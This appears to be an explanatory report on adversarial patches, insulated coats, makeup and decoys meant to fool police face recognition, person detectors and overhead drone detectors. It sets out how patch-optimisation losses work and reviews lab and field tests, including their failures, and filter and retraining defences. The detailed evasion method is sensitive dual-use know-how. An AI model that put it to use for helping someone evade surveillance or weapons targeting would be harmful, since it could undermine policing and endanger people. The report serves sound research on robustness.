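# Patches, camouflage, disguises and decoys against machine surveillance and targeting in the field

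## How machines recognise people and targets, and how they can be misled

Police forces and armies use cameras with image-recognition software to find people and equipment. Some of the people they look for try to fool the software with printed patterns, paint, makeup, masks and dummy weapons. Researchers have measured how well some of these methods work in laboratories and on test ranges. For many of those used at protests and on battlefields, the only evidence is someone's claim that they work.

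People may be able to cause mistakes in the software behind a camera, though they can't bribe a camera to look away as they might a soldier or guard. The question is whether they can cause these mistakes reliably enough to make machines less effective, as bribes can with soldiers and guards.

In this report, a machine enforcer is a system that watches, identifies or strikes people with little or no human judgement in each case. A weak actor is a person or group with far fewer resources than the state or army that runs the machine. An adversarial input is anything someone puts in front of a sensor to make the model behind it err.

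### From the sensor to the action

In most of these systems, a sensor, usually a video camera and sometimes a thermal one, produces a stream of images. A detector then draws a box around each object it finds of a given class, such as "person" or "truck", and gives it a confidence score. The operator sets a threshold, and the system ignores every detection that scores below it. A trick to evade the detector therefore only has to push the score below the threshold, for example from 0.8 to 0.4 when the threshold is 0.5.

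A tracker then links the boxes from one image to the next, so that thirty boxes are treated as one person walking left. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a common design from self-driving cars. The software predicts where each known object should be in the next frame, matches the new boxes to the predictions and corrects its estimate of position and speed. It opens a track only after detecting an object in a set number of consecutive frames, and drops the track after a set number of frames without a detection. For a camera that takes 30 frames a second, the paper cites settings of 6 and 60 frames, so the software keeps tracking a car that the detector loses for a second and a half.

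Some systems stop at classifying the object, since a drone built to attack trucks does not need to distinguish one truck from another. Others go on to identification, which means determining who a particular person is. A person may then check the machine's output before anyone acts on it, a step called human confirmation. The final step is the action, such as a stop, an arrest or a strike. In a missile or a drone, the sensor and software that guide it to its target are called the seeker, and in these weapons the chain can run from detection to impact without anyone checking.

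Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, a review of attacks on surveillance cameras, that a trick should be judged against this whole chain. A trick has to defeat only one stage, but later stages can correct the error. A pattern that beats a detector in one frame may achieve little if the tracker recovers the person a moment later, or if a thermal camera covers the same spot.

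### How face recognition works

Live facial recognition is the best-documented example of such a chain in daily use. London's Metropolitan Police say it has helped officers arrest around 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, divide the process into four steps:

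1. Detection: the software scans the image for faces and puts a box around each. Poor light, or an object that covers part of the face, can defeat it here.
2. Alignment: it locates the eyes, nose and mouth and produces a frontal, evenly lit view.
3. Feature extraction: it turns the geometry of the face into a "faceprint", a set of numbers that stands for that face.
4. Matching: it compares the faceprint with stored ones. Unlocking a phone is a one-to-one comparison with the owner's faceprint. Police who scan a crowd make a one-to-many comparison with a watchlist, the list of people they want to find.

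A disguise is makeup, clothing or an accessory that someone wears to prevent detection or identification of their face. It can work either by keeping the software from finding a face or by changing the faceprint enough that it is no longer close to the stored one.

Facial recognition also uses a threshold to decide whether two faces are close enough to count as a match. For BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, the Metropolitan Police added a correspondent's photograph to their system and let her walk towards the cameras. The software returned a match score of 0.7. Officers told her they treat anything under 0.64 as unreliable and delete the image. Makeup that lowered her score by 10% would have brought it to 0.63, too low to alert officers.

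A false negative occurs when a person on the watchlist walks past and the system raises no alert. A false positive is an alert about someone who is not on the list. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but produces more false positives, which limits how far the police can lower it to catch people in disguise. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) allows false positives for at most about one passer-by in 1,000. In a station used by 50,000 people a day, that is up to about 50 false positives daily.

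The two errors need to be counted separately, but even specialists confuse them. Petrelli and colleagues appear to compare different measures when they describe an impressive increase from 19% in a British police trial of 2018 to 89% in a police study of 2022. The 19% is the share of the system's matches that were correct (8 of 42), while the 89%, reported as positive identification, appears to be the share of known test subjects whom the system picked out. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the two figures show less progress than they seem to.

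False negatives go unnoticed in ordinary use, which makes any claim about disguises in the street hard to verify. A police force cannot count the wanted people its cameras fail to recognise. To measure its misses, British Transport Police has to put its own staff on a test watchlist, send them past the camera and count the alerts. A protester who is not stopped cannot tell whether the makeup worked or the police were not looking for them.

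The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* says that an officer then compares the two images and decides whether they match, and the transport police's policy rules out any action on an alert alone. Under these rules the officer, not the machine, decides whether to act, but the safeguard depends on how seriously the officer takes the check. Computer Weekly reports that Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's trials in 2019, found a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to approach the people the system had matched, even when the match was wrong.

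### Three aims

Someone who wants to mislead such a chain may want the detector to mark nothing or the face to match nobody. They may instead want to pass one thing off as another, such as a tank as a truck or one person as someone else. Or they may want the machine to report an object that does not exist. A decoy, a false object that the enemy is meant to take for a real target, serves this last purpose. So does a pattern that produces what Dela Cruz and colleagues call ghost detections, which can flood a system and distract its operators.

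Petrelli and colleagues use more specific terms for faces. In impersonation, the system identifies the wearer as one chosen person. In dodging, it identifies the wearer as anybody else, and in evasion, it recognises nobody. Evasion is enough against a watchlist, because nearly everyone who passes the camera matches no one on the list, and a wanted person who also matches no one does not stand out.

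Human review is better at catching decoys and impersonation than hiding. An officer who checks a face-recognition alert can notice that the two faces differ, and an analyst watching a drone's video may notice that a gun barrel is a length of pipe. But when people review only what the machine reports, they can't correct its false negatives, because they are never alerted to the people it missed. This favours hiding over pretending, since someone using a decoy has to fool both the machine and the reviewer.

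### Computed patterns and unfamiliar appearances

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to change a model's output when a camera captures it. A program uses an actual model to alter the pattern step by step, lowering the detector's score. An object can also mislead a model without any such computation, because its appearance is out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training images. A truck painted with bold stripes may be an example.

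The maker of a computed pattern knows how well it works on at least one model before anyone wears it, while someone who relies on an odd appearance has no such test result. A detector may miss a striped truck, or it may still recognise the truck by its wheels and cab. The detector's owner can also retrain the model with pictures of striped trucks. Similar training can help counter computed patterns, but it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary images, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

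Outside the laboratory, people mostly use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite the American identity-checking service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. This figure covers only the attempts the company noticed, so we don't know how many others succeeded. They also cite a study of 100 web pages whose makers had tried to evade a commercial detector of fraudulent pages. The researchers found cropping, masking and blurring, but no sign of computed patterns.

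How well a computed pattern can work depends on what its maker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's inner workings but can often submit images and see the outputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. A person in front of a police camera cannot test a pattern this way because the camera does not show them a score, and they may first learn that the pattern has failed when an officer approaches them.

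The remaining option is transfer, in which the attacker designs the pattern on another model and hopes that it also works on the real one. This is plausible because models with the same task tend to draw the line between "person" and "not a person" in similar places. But the pattern must also survive printing and then photography, and *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated tests, describes the loss in this process as often uncontrollable and unpredictable. Angle and shadow alone can change the outcome, and distance also matters. In the physical trials of *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), with 20 attempts at each combination of distance and angle, the patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, which is closer than a camera on a lamppost usually is.

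### Single frames and whole encounters

Published success rates usually refer to single images, but a person walking past a camera appears in many frames. Suppose that a patch hides its wearer in 90% of frames and that the camera takes 30 frames as the wearer passes. The chance of escaping detection in all 30 depends on how the errors are correlated. If they are independent, the chance is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that the patch works in every frame of a passage or in none, the chance is 90%.

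The result also depends on what the system does with a detection. With the tracker settings that Jia and colleagues cite, the same patch gives its wearer these chances of escape:

| What the wearer has to avoid | Independent errors | Perfectly correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| A single detection in 30 frames | 4% | 90% |
| Six detections in a row within 30 frames, which would open a track | over 99.99% | 90% |
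| A single detection in 60 frames, when a track already exists | 0.2% | 90% |

The setting that stops a tracker from following false alarms therefore helps a person who enters the picture already wearing the patch. Once the tracker has picked someone up, the setting that carries it over brief gaps in detection makes it harder for them to escape. Jia and colleagues concluded that to erase an object from an existing track, an attack must succeed in more than 98% of frames, which no attack on detectors achieved at the time. Even at 98%, the chance of succeeding in 60 frames in a row would be only 30% if errors were independent. The researchers also found that errors in two or three frames can sometimes send the tracker's prediction in the wrong direction, so that it loses the real object.

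Real errors fall between the two columns. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same pose in nearly the same light, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test in which a camera was driven towards a person with a printed patch. Within 4 metres, a small detector's longest unbroken run of misses lasted more than two seconds. If errors were independent, a patch that worked in 90% of frames would work throughout a given two seconds of video, at 30 frames a second, only about once in 550 tries. Over a longer walk, though, the wearer turns, the cloth folds and the distance changes, so the misses may give way to a run of detections.

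Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, report three figures for their garments: the average share of frames in which the detector misses the wearer, the detector's mean confidence in the frames where it is most confident, and the share of whole videos in which it never finds the wearer. The first and third figures can differ widely. One shirt might hide its wearer in nine out of ten frames of every video, while another might hide its wearer throughout nine videos out of ten and fail completely in the tenth. Both would score 90% by frames, but by whole videos the first would score 0% and the second 90%.

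Detectors that combine several frames before deciding are another obstacle to attacks. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested one on recorded driving scenes and found that the detector filtered out earlier attacks whose effect varied from frame to frame. The paper reports that its own attack, which keeps its effect steady, got through.

British Transport Police count each time a person walks past the camera, however many frames the system needs to recognise them. If five people on the test list each walk by twice and the system correctly raises nine alerts, its recognition rate is 90%. Patch researchers often report a relative drop instead. Lian and colleagues divide the detector's score under attack by its score without the attack, then subtract the result from 1 to get the success rate. If a detector finds 80% of people without patches and 20% of people with them, the patches have a 75% success rate,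 even though the detector already missed a fifth of people without patches. Subtracting this success rate from a police recognition rate therefore does not give the odds of walking past a camera unrecognised.

Few studies measure those odds directly. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that physical tests are often unsystematic and present isolated successes, which hide how limited the patches are. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe five successive stages of testing, from digital tests on single frames, through changes of distance and camera, to tracking over time and combined visible and thermal sensors. They find that most papers cover only the early stages.

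## Printed patches that hide a person from a detector

In 2019 Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé, based in Leuven, Belgium, computed a colourful square pattern and printed it. When a person held the print in front of their body, YOLOv2 no longer detected them. YOLOv2 is an early member of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a popular family of fast detectors. Much of the later work on hiding people from detectors builds on this method, and researchers still use the Leuven patch to benchmark new attacks and defences.

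### How a program computes the patch

YOLOv2 considers many candidate boxes in each image and gives each one an objectness score, the probability that the box contains an object. The Leuven program starts with a square of random noise, pastes it onto photographs of people and runs the detector. It uses the detector's internal calculations to work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the scores. It then changes every pixel slightly to lower the scores and repeats the process with the new square. The attack is white-box because it needs access to those internal calculations.

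The program tries to make a sum of three quantities as small as possible:

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + \alpha L_{\text{TV}} + \beta L_{\text{print}}$$

The term $L_{\text{obj}} = \max(s_1, \dots, s_n)$ is the highest objectness score among the $n$ candidate boxes. The program tries to lower the maximum because a single box above the confidence threshold is enough for the detector to mark the person. If forty boxes score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the average is only 0.12, but the detector still marks the person.

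$L_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation, is a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. For each pixel, the program takes the difference $d$ between its value and that of the pixel below, and the difference $r$ between its value and that of the pixel to the right. It then combines the two and adds up the results for the whole patch:

$$L_{\text{TV}} = \sum_{\text{all pixels}} \sqrt{d^2 + r^2}$$

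A plain patch scores zero. In a checkerboard of black (0) and white (1) pixels, almost every pixel adds √2 (about 1.4) to the score. Printers and cameras blur such fine detail, so a pattern that depended on it would stop working once printed.

$L_{\text{print}}$ is a penalty that grows as the patch's colours move away from those a printer can reproduce. Without it, the program might choose a bright green that a screen can show but a printer cannot reproduce. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the two penalties count. If they are too high, the patch prints well but does not hide people from the detector.

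A patch that works in one photograph might work only at that size and angle. At each step, the program therefore resizes and rotates the patch at random, changes its brightness and contrast, and adds noise. It then minimises the average, or expected, value of $L_{\text{obj}}$ over these random changes. A wearer can't choose how far away the camera is or how the light falls, so a pattern that works fairly well in most conditions is more useful than one that works perfectly in a single pose. But the average can be low even if the patch fails completely in some conditions, and the program prepares the patch only for the changes that its designers simulated.

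The pattern reduces detection much more than an ordinary object covering the same part of the body would. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* tests this on the INRIA photographs, a standard collection of pictures of pedestrians. It uses average precision, which combines the share of people the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are right, and sets YOLOv2's score on unaltered photographs at 100%. Average precision fell to 92% with a square of random noise on each person and to 25% with the Leuven patch. A version of the patch computed without the printing penalty lowered it only to 45%, although nothing was printed for this test. Each figure comes from a single patch, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

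Published figures for the same attack can differ widely. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports an average precision of 5.7% for the Leuven patch against YOLOv2, also on the INRIA photographs, which is less than a quarter of the other paper's figure. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) complain in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* that studies use different settings and patch placements, which makes comparison unfair. A percentage from one paper is therefore a poor guide to how the same patch would perform in another test, and an even poorer guide to how it would perform against a police camera.

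### From paper to clothing

Unlike a sheet of card, a shirt creases and stretches as its wearer moves. Kaidi Xu and colleagues extended the method to moving cloth in 2020 with their adversarial T-shirt. They added a mathematical model of wrinkling fabric to the random changes used to design the pattern, so that the program searched for one that would still work when the fabric folded.

The T-shirt worked only from the front, according to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Later designers covered whole outfits instead. AdvTexture (2022) repeats a pattern across the cloth so that it faces the camera from any side. AdvCaT (2023) does something similar with shapes that resemble ordinary camouflage.

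### Tests with volunteers, cut-outs and a phone

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* adds two aims to the Leuven objective of lowering the detector's scores. Its patch also pushes the detector's boxes away from the person and interferes with the clean-up step, which keeps the best of the several overlapping boxes that detectors usually draw around one person and deletes the others. On digital images, the patch cut YOLOv2's average precision to 0.9%, but Faster R-CNN, a slower detector of a different design, still reached 28%.

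Volunteers then wore a printed version, 24 centimetres square, in offices, corridors and places with cluttered backgrounds. For the measured trials, they stood 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres from the camera and either faced it or turned 30 degrees to either side, making 180 attempts across the nine positions. The patch worked best when the wearer faced the camera, and the paper calls its success at 30 degrees "acceptable". The paper does not name the detector used in these trials. It treats 1.5 metres as long range for surveillance, which favours the patch. To fill as much of the picture at 10 metres as it does at 1.5, the patch would have to be 1.6 metres wide.

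A patch also loses detail with distance, because each camera pixel covers a larger piece of it and records a mixture of its colours. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* tries to solve this by building the patch from several thousand small areas, each in a single colour, and adjusting their borders as well as their colours. Two such patches cut YOLOv2's average precision on digital images to 22% and 16%, somewhat lower than the 25% achieved by the Leuven patch.

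For the physical test, the researchers placed life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Danny DeVito, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They showed the patches on a screen, with a black screen and random noise for comparison. The cut-outs' fixed poses kept the conditions the same for every patch. The camera stood 2 to 9 metres away and up to 45 degrees to the side. At most distances and angles, the clustered patches lowered YOLOv2's scores more than the Leuven patch did. All the patches tended to weaken with distance, but erratically. The researchers attribute the large jumps to factors such as lighting and losses in the camera. Using a screen made the comparison between patches fairer, but it also removed the errors that printing would add.

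The same team tested its patches on real people who turned, stepped aside and stretched out their arms. Both the clustered and the Leuven patch failed in most of the turned and shifted positions. The patches, computed for YOLOv2, were also less effective against other detectors. On digital images, the largest version of YOLOv5 still reached an average precision of 78%, and Faster R-CNN about 70%. In physical tests with other detectors, the team found the results "not good enough to be reported". These failures matter more to a weak actor than the success against YOLOv2, which is almost a decade old, because someone walking past a camera rarely knows which detector it uses.

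Zheng and colleagues tested a wider range of patches. They took 540 pictures of 30 patch designs with an iPhone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five levels of light and from angles up to 90 degrees to either side. The detector's average precision recovered from 60% at 3 metres to 85% at 9 metres. Detectors usually find people less easily at longer range, so the patches may have lost more of their effect than those 25 points suggest. The patches also became less effective as the light grew stronger, and they worked best within about 30 degrees of head-on. The test averaged 18 pictures per design across 15 combinations of distance and light, as well as different angles, so there were few pictures of each design under any one condition. The paper leaves patches on clothing to future work.

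### What goes wrong between the file and the street

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how much of a patch's effect is lost when it is printed. They computed patches for a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, and photographed each object from half a metre away. YOLOv3's average confidence was 0.96 without a patch, 0.55 with the patches pasted into the image files, and 0.88 with the same patches printed and stuck on the objects. For Faster R-CNN, with patches from a related method, the three figures were 0.98, 0.77 and 0.93. The printed patches kept only about a fifth of the digital reduction for YOLOv3 and about a quarter for Faster R-CNN.

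A poor printer doesn't explain this, since the team used an industrial machine that costs about $35,000. The colours still came out differently, and 99% of the pixels in the photographed patches differed from the digital version. That percentage overstates the difference because it counts even the smallest change. Camera noise alone changed 78% of the pixels between two photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. However, printing shifted some colours much further than camera noise did. On a scale from 0 to 255, the largest change in any pixel averaged 221 between the digital and the printed patch, compared with 75 between two photographs of the same scene.

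A patch is sensitive to such shifts because the program adjusts its pixels together to suit one detector's calculations. A person would still recognise the printed pattern, but the detector may respond to it differently. Biton and colleagues avoided the problem by projecting the patch onto the object instead of printing it. They photographed the result, changed the pattern and projected it again, so that the computation took errors in colour and lighting into account. The method needs a projector and an object that stays still, so it can't be used on someone walking down a street.

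In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested patches printed on ordinary paper. They arranged a bottle, a cup, a plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person in a room. One patch, computed for YOLOv3, was placed near the objects and was meant to suppress all detections. Another, computed for YOLOv5, covered part of the object it was meant to hide.

The second kind lowered the detector's confidence score for the person in the picture from 0.70 to 0.19. When the patch was turned by 30 degrees, the score was between 0.19 and 0.52, depending on the direction, and at 60 degrees it was between 0.37 and 0.64. Tilting a patch squeezes its pattern in the image, and once the tilt goes beyond what the program simulated, the pattern that reaches the detector is quite different from the one the program tested.

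Light was harder to simulate than angle. In the digital version of the scene, changes in brightness made little difference to how well the patch near the objects worked, but in the room the patch lost all its effect once the picture became overexposed. Overexposure turns bright areas white, which erases the colour differences that make up the pattern. Zheng and colleagues also found that stronger light weakened patches.

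The largest gap between the real and simulated results came under a coloured lamp. Schack and colleagues lit the room with it, then tried to recreate the scene by changing the colours of an ordinary photograph. With the patch in place, the detector's average precision was 0.40 in the room and 0.14 in the simulation, which the paper describes as a discrepancy of about 64%. That figure applies only to this case. The researchers chose their colour adjustments with a small neural network trained on 23 photographs, so a better simulation might have narrowed the gap. Still, a lamp changes more than the overall tint of a picture, because every surface reflects its light differently. The simulation also did not predict that the real patch would hardly work at all under blue to violet light.

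### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so a pattern printed in coloured ink barely shows up. To make a pattern visible in a thermal image, the wearer has to change how much heat reaches the camera from different parts of the body. Zhu and colleagues did this by placing small squares of insulating material inside a coat. The squares look dark to a thermal camera, but the coat looks normal in ordinary light. Since there are no colours to adjust, a program computes only the position and orientation of each square.

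More insulation helps the wearer only up to a point. In simulation, the success rate rose from 22% with 6 insulating squares to 86% with 36, then fell slightly at 48 and 60. The same group had earlier found that fully insulated clothing had little effect. A likely reason is that an evenly dark figure still has the outline of a person, while scattered dark squares break up that outline.

Eight volunteers wore the coat indoors and outdoors, and turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera. The researchers extracted 6,000 images from 100 videos and divided them equally between three kinds of clothing. YOLOv9, which they had retrained on thermal images, missed the wearer at these rates:

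| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 7% | 8% |
| Coat with squares in random places | 27% | 23% |
| Coat with squares in computed places | 80% | 77% |

Comparison with the random coat shows that most of the effect comes from the computed layout, not the insulation. The effect was only slightly weaker in the physical test than in simulation, falling from 86% to about 80%. This may be because Zhu and colleagues built their digital models of the body and the coat from real thermal photographs taken by day and by night.

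These results come from a white-box attack at a high threshold. Zhu and colleagues ignored every detection with a score below 0.7, whereas *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* gives about 0.5 as typical. In their simulations, the coat was less effective at lower thresholds. The rates also count single images, not a person's whole walk past a camera. Above about 30 degrees Celsius, the squares become nearly as warm as the body and the pattern fades. Zhu and colleagues also report that a coat computed on several detectors at once worked on detectors outside that group.

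A fixed pattern that blends into a city street may stand out against trees. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose a panel of 24 units that can switch between patterns. An electrical signal changes how strongly each unit gives off heat, without changing its temperature. Most of the team work at China's National University of Defense Technology, and they present the panel as a way to protect military equipment, although the patterns in the paper are computed to hide pedestrians. They claim an average success rate of 77% with a fixed pattern and up to 92% when the panel switches to suit its surroundings. The 15-point difference overstates the benefit of switching because it compares an average with a best case.

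The table lists the other physical tests.

| Test | What carried the pattern | Place and distance | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | Volunteers | Offices, corridors, cluttered places; 0.5–1.5 m | Not named |
| *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* | Screen with cardboard cut-outs; a looser test with people | Laboratory; 2–9 m for the cut-outs | YOLOv2 |
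| Zheng and colleagues | Printed patches, not on clothing | 3–9 m | Not named |
| Biton and colleagues | Five objects, no people | Laboratory; 0.5 m | YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN |
| Schack and colleagues | Household objects and a picture of a person | One room | YOLOv3, YOLOv5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Eight volunteers in coats | Indoors and outdoors; 3–7 m, and up to 10 m in a separate test | YOLOv9, retrained on thermal images |

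In these papers, "real world" mostly means that the pattern physically existed. The researchers pointed their own cameras at cooperative volunteers or at objects, and ran their own copies of the detectors. None of the tests in the table included a tracker or measured success beyond 10 metres, which is a short distance for a street camera and very short for an overhead one.

### Filters and retraining

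The owner of a detector can try to remove patches from images before the detector processes them. A filter searches each image for areas that look like a patch and blacks them out or smooths them. Zheng and colleagues tested nine such filters on eleven detectors, with patches computed for each detector. Without a filter, average precision for people was 31% overall, though it ranged from 5% for one detector to 65% for YOLOv7. The three best filters raised the overall figure to about 76%.

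One of those three, PAD, takes around 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for live video. It also did worse in the physical test than expected from its digital results, because it sometimes misidentified people as patches and blanked them out, which hid them from the detector.

Filters are least effective against patches that look natural, such as a picture of a dog, but these patches also hide a person less well even without a filter. The detectors kept an average precision of 71% to 73% against two natural-looking kinds, compared with 34% against the Leuven patch. The best filter overall raised average precision by 38 points against the Leuven patch, but by only 7 to 10 points against the natural-looking ones. A patch designed so that a filter will miss it or a guard won't notice it therefore hides its wearer less well from the detector.

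Zheng and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the filters' training examples. Natural-looking patches differ from garish ones and from each other, so a filter trained on a narrow selection fails to recognise them. After the team retrained three filters on a more varied collection, one filter's average precision rose from 34% to 64% against T-shirt patterns that were not in its training data. But an attacker who knows which filter the owner uses can include it in the computation and search for a patch that defeats both the filter and the detector. Several of the filters failed against such attacks.

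Adversarial training changes the detector itself. During training, a program repeatedly computes a harmful pattern for the detector in its current state, and then adjusts the detector so that it finds the object anyway. In symbols, training looks for the settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ the correct answer, $f_\theta$ the detector, $\delta$ the pattern and $\mathcal{L}$ the detector's error. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who wants the largest possible error, and the outer minimum represents the owner, who wants the error to be small even under that attack.

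Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, applied this method to Faster R-CNN and compared it with earlier defences, including filters. They computed each attack with full knowledge of the defence. The table shows average precision for detecting people. The clothing tests used simulated people.

| Attack | No defence | Best of ten filters and other add-ons | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven patch | 37% | 64% | 78% |
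| Clothing with a repeating pattern (AdvTexture) | 0.2% | 6% | 60% |
| Clothing that resembles camouflage (AdvCaT) | 0.3% | 6% | 56% |

The add-on defenses were almost useless against patterns covering a whole outfit. Most were designed for small patches, and a filter that removed a pattern covering the entire body would remove the person too. Retraining the detector avoids this problem because it doesn't alter the image.

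A detector that Li and colleagues trained with patches alone scored 35% against the Leuven patch, no better than an untreated one. The score rose to 73% when they also covered every training image with very faint computed noise, which forces the detector to cope with interference anywhere in the picture but leaves enough of the person visible for it to learn from. Concentrating the patches on the areas where the detector was most vulnerable raised the score to 78%.

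In this case, average precision on unaltered INRIA photographs fell only from 96.2% to 95.4%, and a shortcut kept the amount of computation close to that of ordinary training. The benefit depends on the detector, though. Against the Leuven patch, PBCAT raised the average precision of FCOS, another detector design, only from 54% to 58%. The paper does not test YOLO detectors, the usual target of patch research. Its physical evidence consists of four videos of people in patterned clothing, in which the retrained detector found the wearers in "most frames".

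Li and colleagues argue that testing a defence digitally is enough, because attacks usually weaken when printed. The losses Biton and colleagues measured support this. A detector that withstands the perfect digital pattern will probably withstand a faded copy on a shirt.

Detectors retrained with PBCAT still missed many people wearing the clothing patterns when the attacker could compute the patterns on the retrained detector. Li and colleagues also tried two attacks designed to transfer between detectors, and both lost almost all their effect.

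## Patches and camouflage seen from the air

In the physical tests described so far, the camera was at most 10 metres from the pattern. A surveillance drone films from tens or hundreds of metres up, and its footage mostly shows roofs, heads and shoulders. In 2022 a team from Georgetown University and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reported that printed patches were "entirely ineffective" when tested under these conditions in a Californian desert. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report that computed camouflage does fool detectors from above, but most of them tested it on edited photographs, in simulators or on model cars.

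### The desert test

For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving around a property in Kern County. The drone followed the Jeep through 22 video sequences, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 metres), though in some it climbed, descended or swooped towards the vehicle. The sun glared off the Jeep, its wheels threw up dust, and trees hid parts of it, which made the site difficult for both the patches and the detectors.

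The team ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage. One was trained only on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The other three were trained further on images from satellites, aircraft or a low-flying drone. None was trained on footage of this site, which the team considered realistic because many users would adapt an existing detector with whatever images they could get.

The patches came from a method that Lee and Kolter published in 2019. It searches for the pattern that makes a detector's output as wrong as possible in every respect, whereas the Leuven program lowers the detector's scores. The resulting patch makes the detector draw many boxes around things that don't exist, and sometimes miss real objects nearby. For each detector, the team computed one patch of 160 by 160 pixels and another of 320 by 320, and pasted them into the test images. They also pasted squares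 of random noise into the images to see how much of the effect came from covering part of the picture.

The table shows average precision without a patch, with noise and with a computed patch. Each figure is an average over ten thresholds for how closely the predicted box must fit the vehicle, so it is lower than a score that accepts a loose fit. The detector trained only on COCO scored zero even without a patch.

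| Detector's further training | No patch | Noise, small / large | Computed patch, small / large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 5% | 4% / 3% | 0% / 2% |
| Images from aircraft | 45% | 40% / 27% | 19% / 0% |
| Images from a low-flying drone | 71% | 71% / 71% | 14% / 2% |

On screen, the patches badly degraded the two detectors that had worked reasonably well, but they did not necessarily hide the vehicles. With the large patch, the last detector's precision fell to 2%, while its recall, the share of vehicles it found, fell only from 77% to 73%. It still drew boxes around most of the vehicles, along with a great many false ones. Recall also counts boxes with low scores, so some of these detections may have scored below a normal confidence threshold.

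For the physical test, the team printed patches on matte paper 4 feet (1.2 metres) square. They fixed some to the roof of the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They also tried smaller sheets and a fabric paper. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. In the published frames, the detectors drew no false boxes on the patch and still labelled the Jeep a truck, except in one close-up where they labelled it a building.

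The team put the patch on the Jeep's roof so that it would pass many different backgrounds. That was a reasonable place to test whether the patch had any effect, but even a working patch there would not have hidden the Jeep, because the false boxes would have appeared on top of the vehicle.

A printing or programming error could also have caused the failure. To check, the researchers photographed the patches close up with a phone. The detector drew many false boxes on them and none on a plain white wall, so the printed patches had kept at least part of their effect. A digital patch pasted into an image of the desert also worked, so the unfamiliar scenery was not the cause. But the effect disappeared in a phone picture of the whole Jeep with several patches attached. The most likely remaining explanations were the lighting and the size of the patches in the picture.

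To test the effect of size, the team shrank a digital patch to 89.5% of its original size and left the rest of the image unchanged. The patch stopped working, as it did when they resized the image but not the patch. They show this on only one example, so it doesn't establish how often such a small change is enough. But the change in size in the desert was far larger than 10%.

### How height erases a pattern

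When a camera points straight down from height $h$, the width of ground that each pixel covers is

$$g = \frac{2h \tan(\alpha/2)}{n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle that the lens takes in and $n$ is the number of pixels across the picture. A patch of width $w$ then covers $w/g$ pixels from side to side. Doubling the height doubles $g$ and halves the number of pixels across the patch.

At 10 cm per pixel, a patch 1 metre square covers 10 by 10 pixels. At twice the height, each pixel covers 20 cm and the patch covers only 5 by 5. If the patch has black and white stripes, each 10 cm wide, the camera can just record them from the lower height, provided they line up with its pixels. From the greater height, every pixel covers equal areas of black and white, so the patch appears plain grey. A computed pattern loses its fine detail in the same way.

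The program also has less control over what the detector receives. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch of 160 by 160 pixels gives the program 76,800 values to adjust. If the camera records the patch as 5 by 5 pixels, only 75 values reach the detector.

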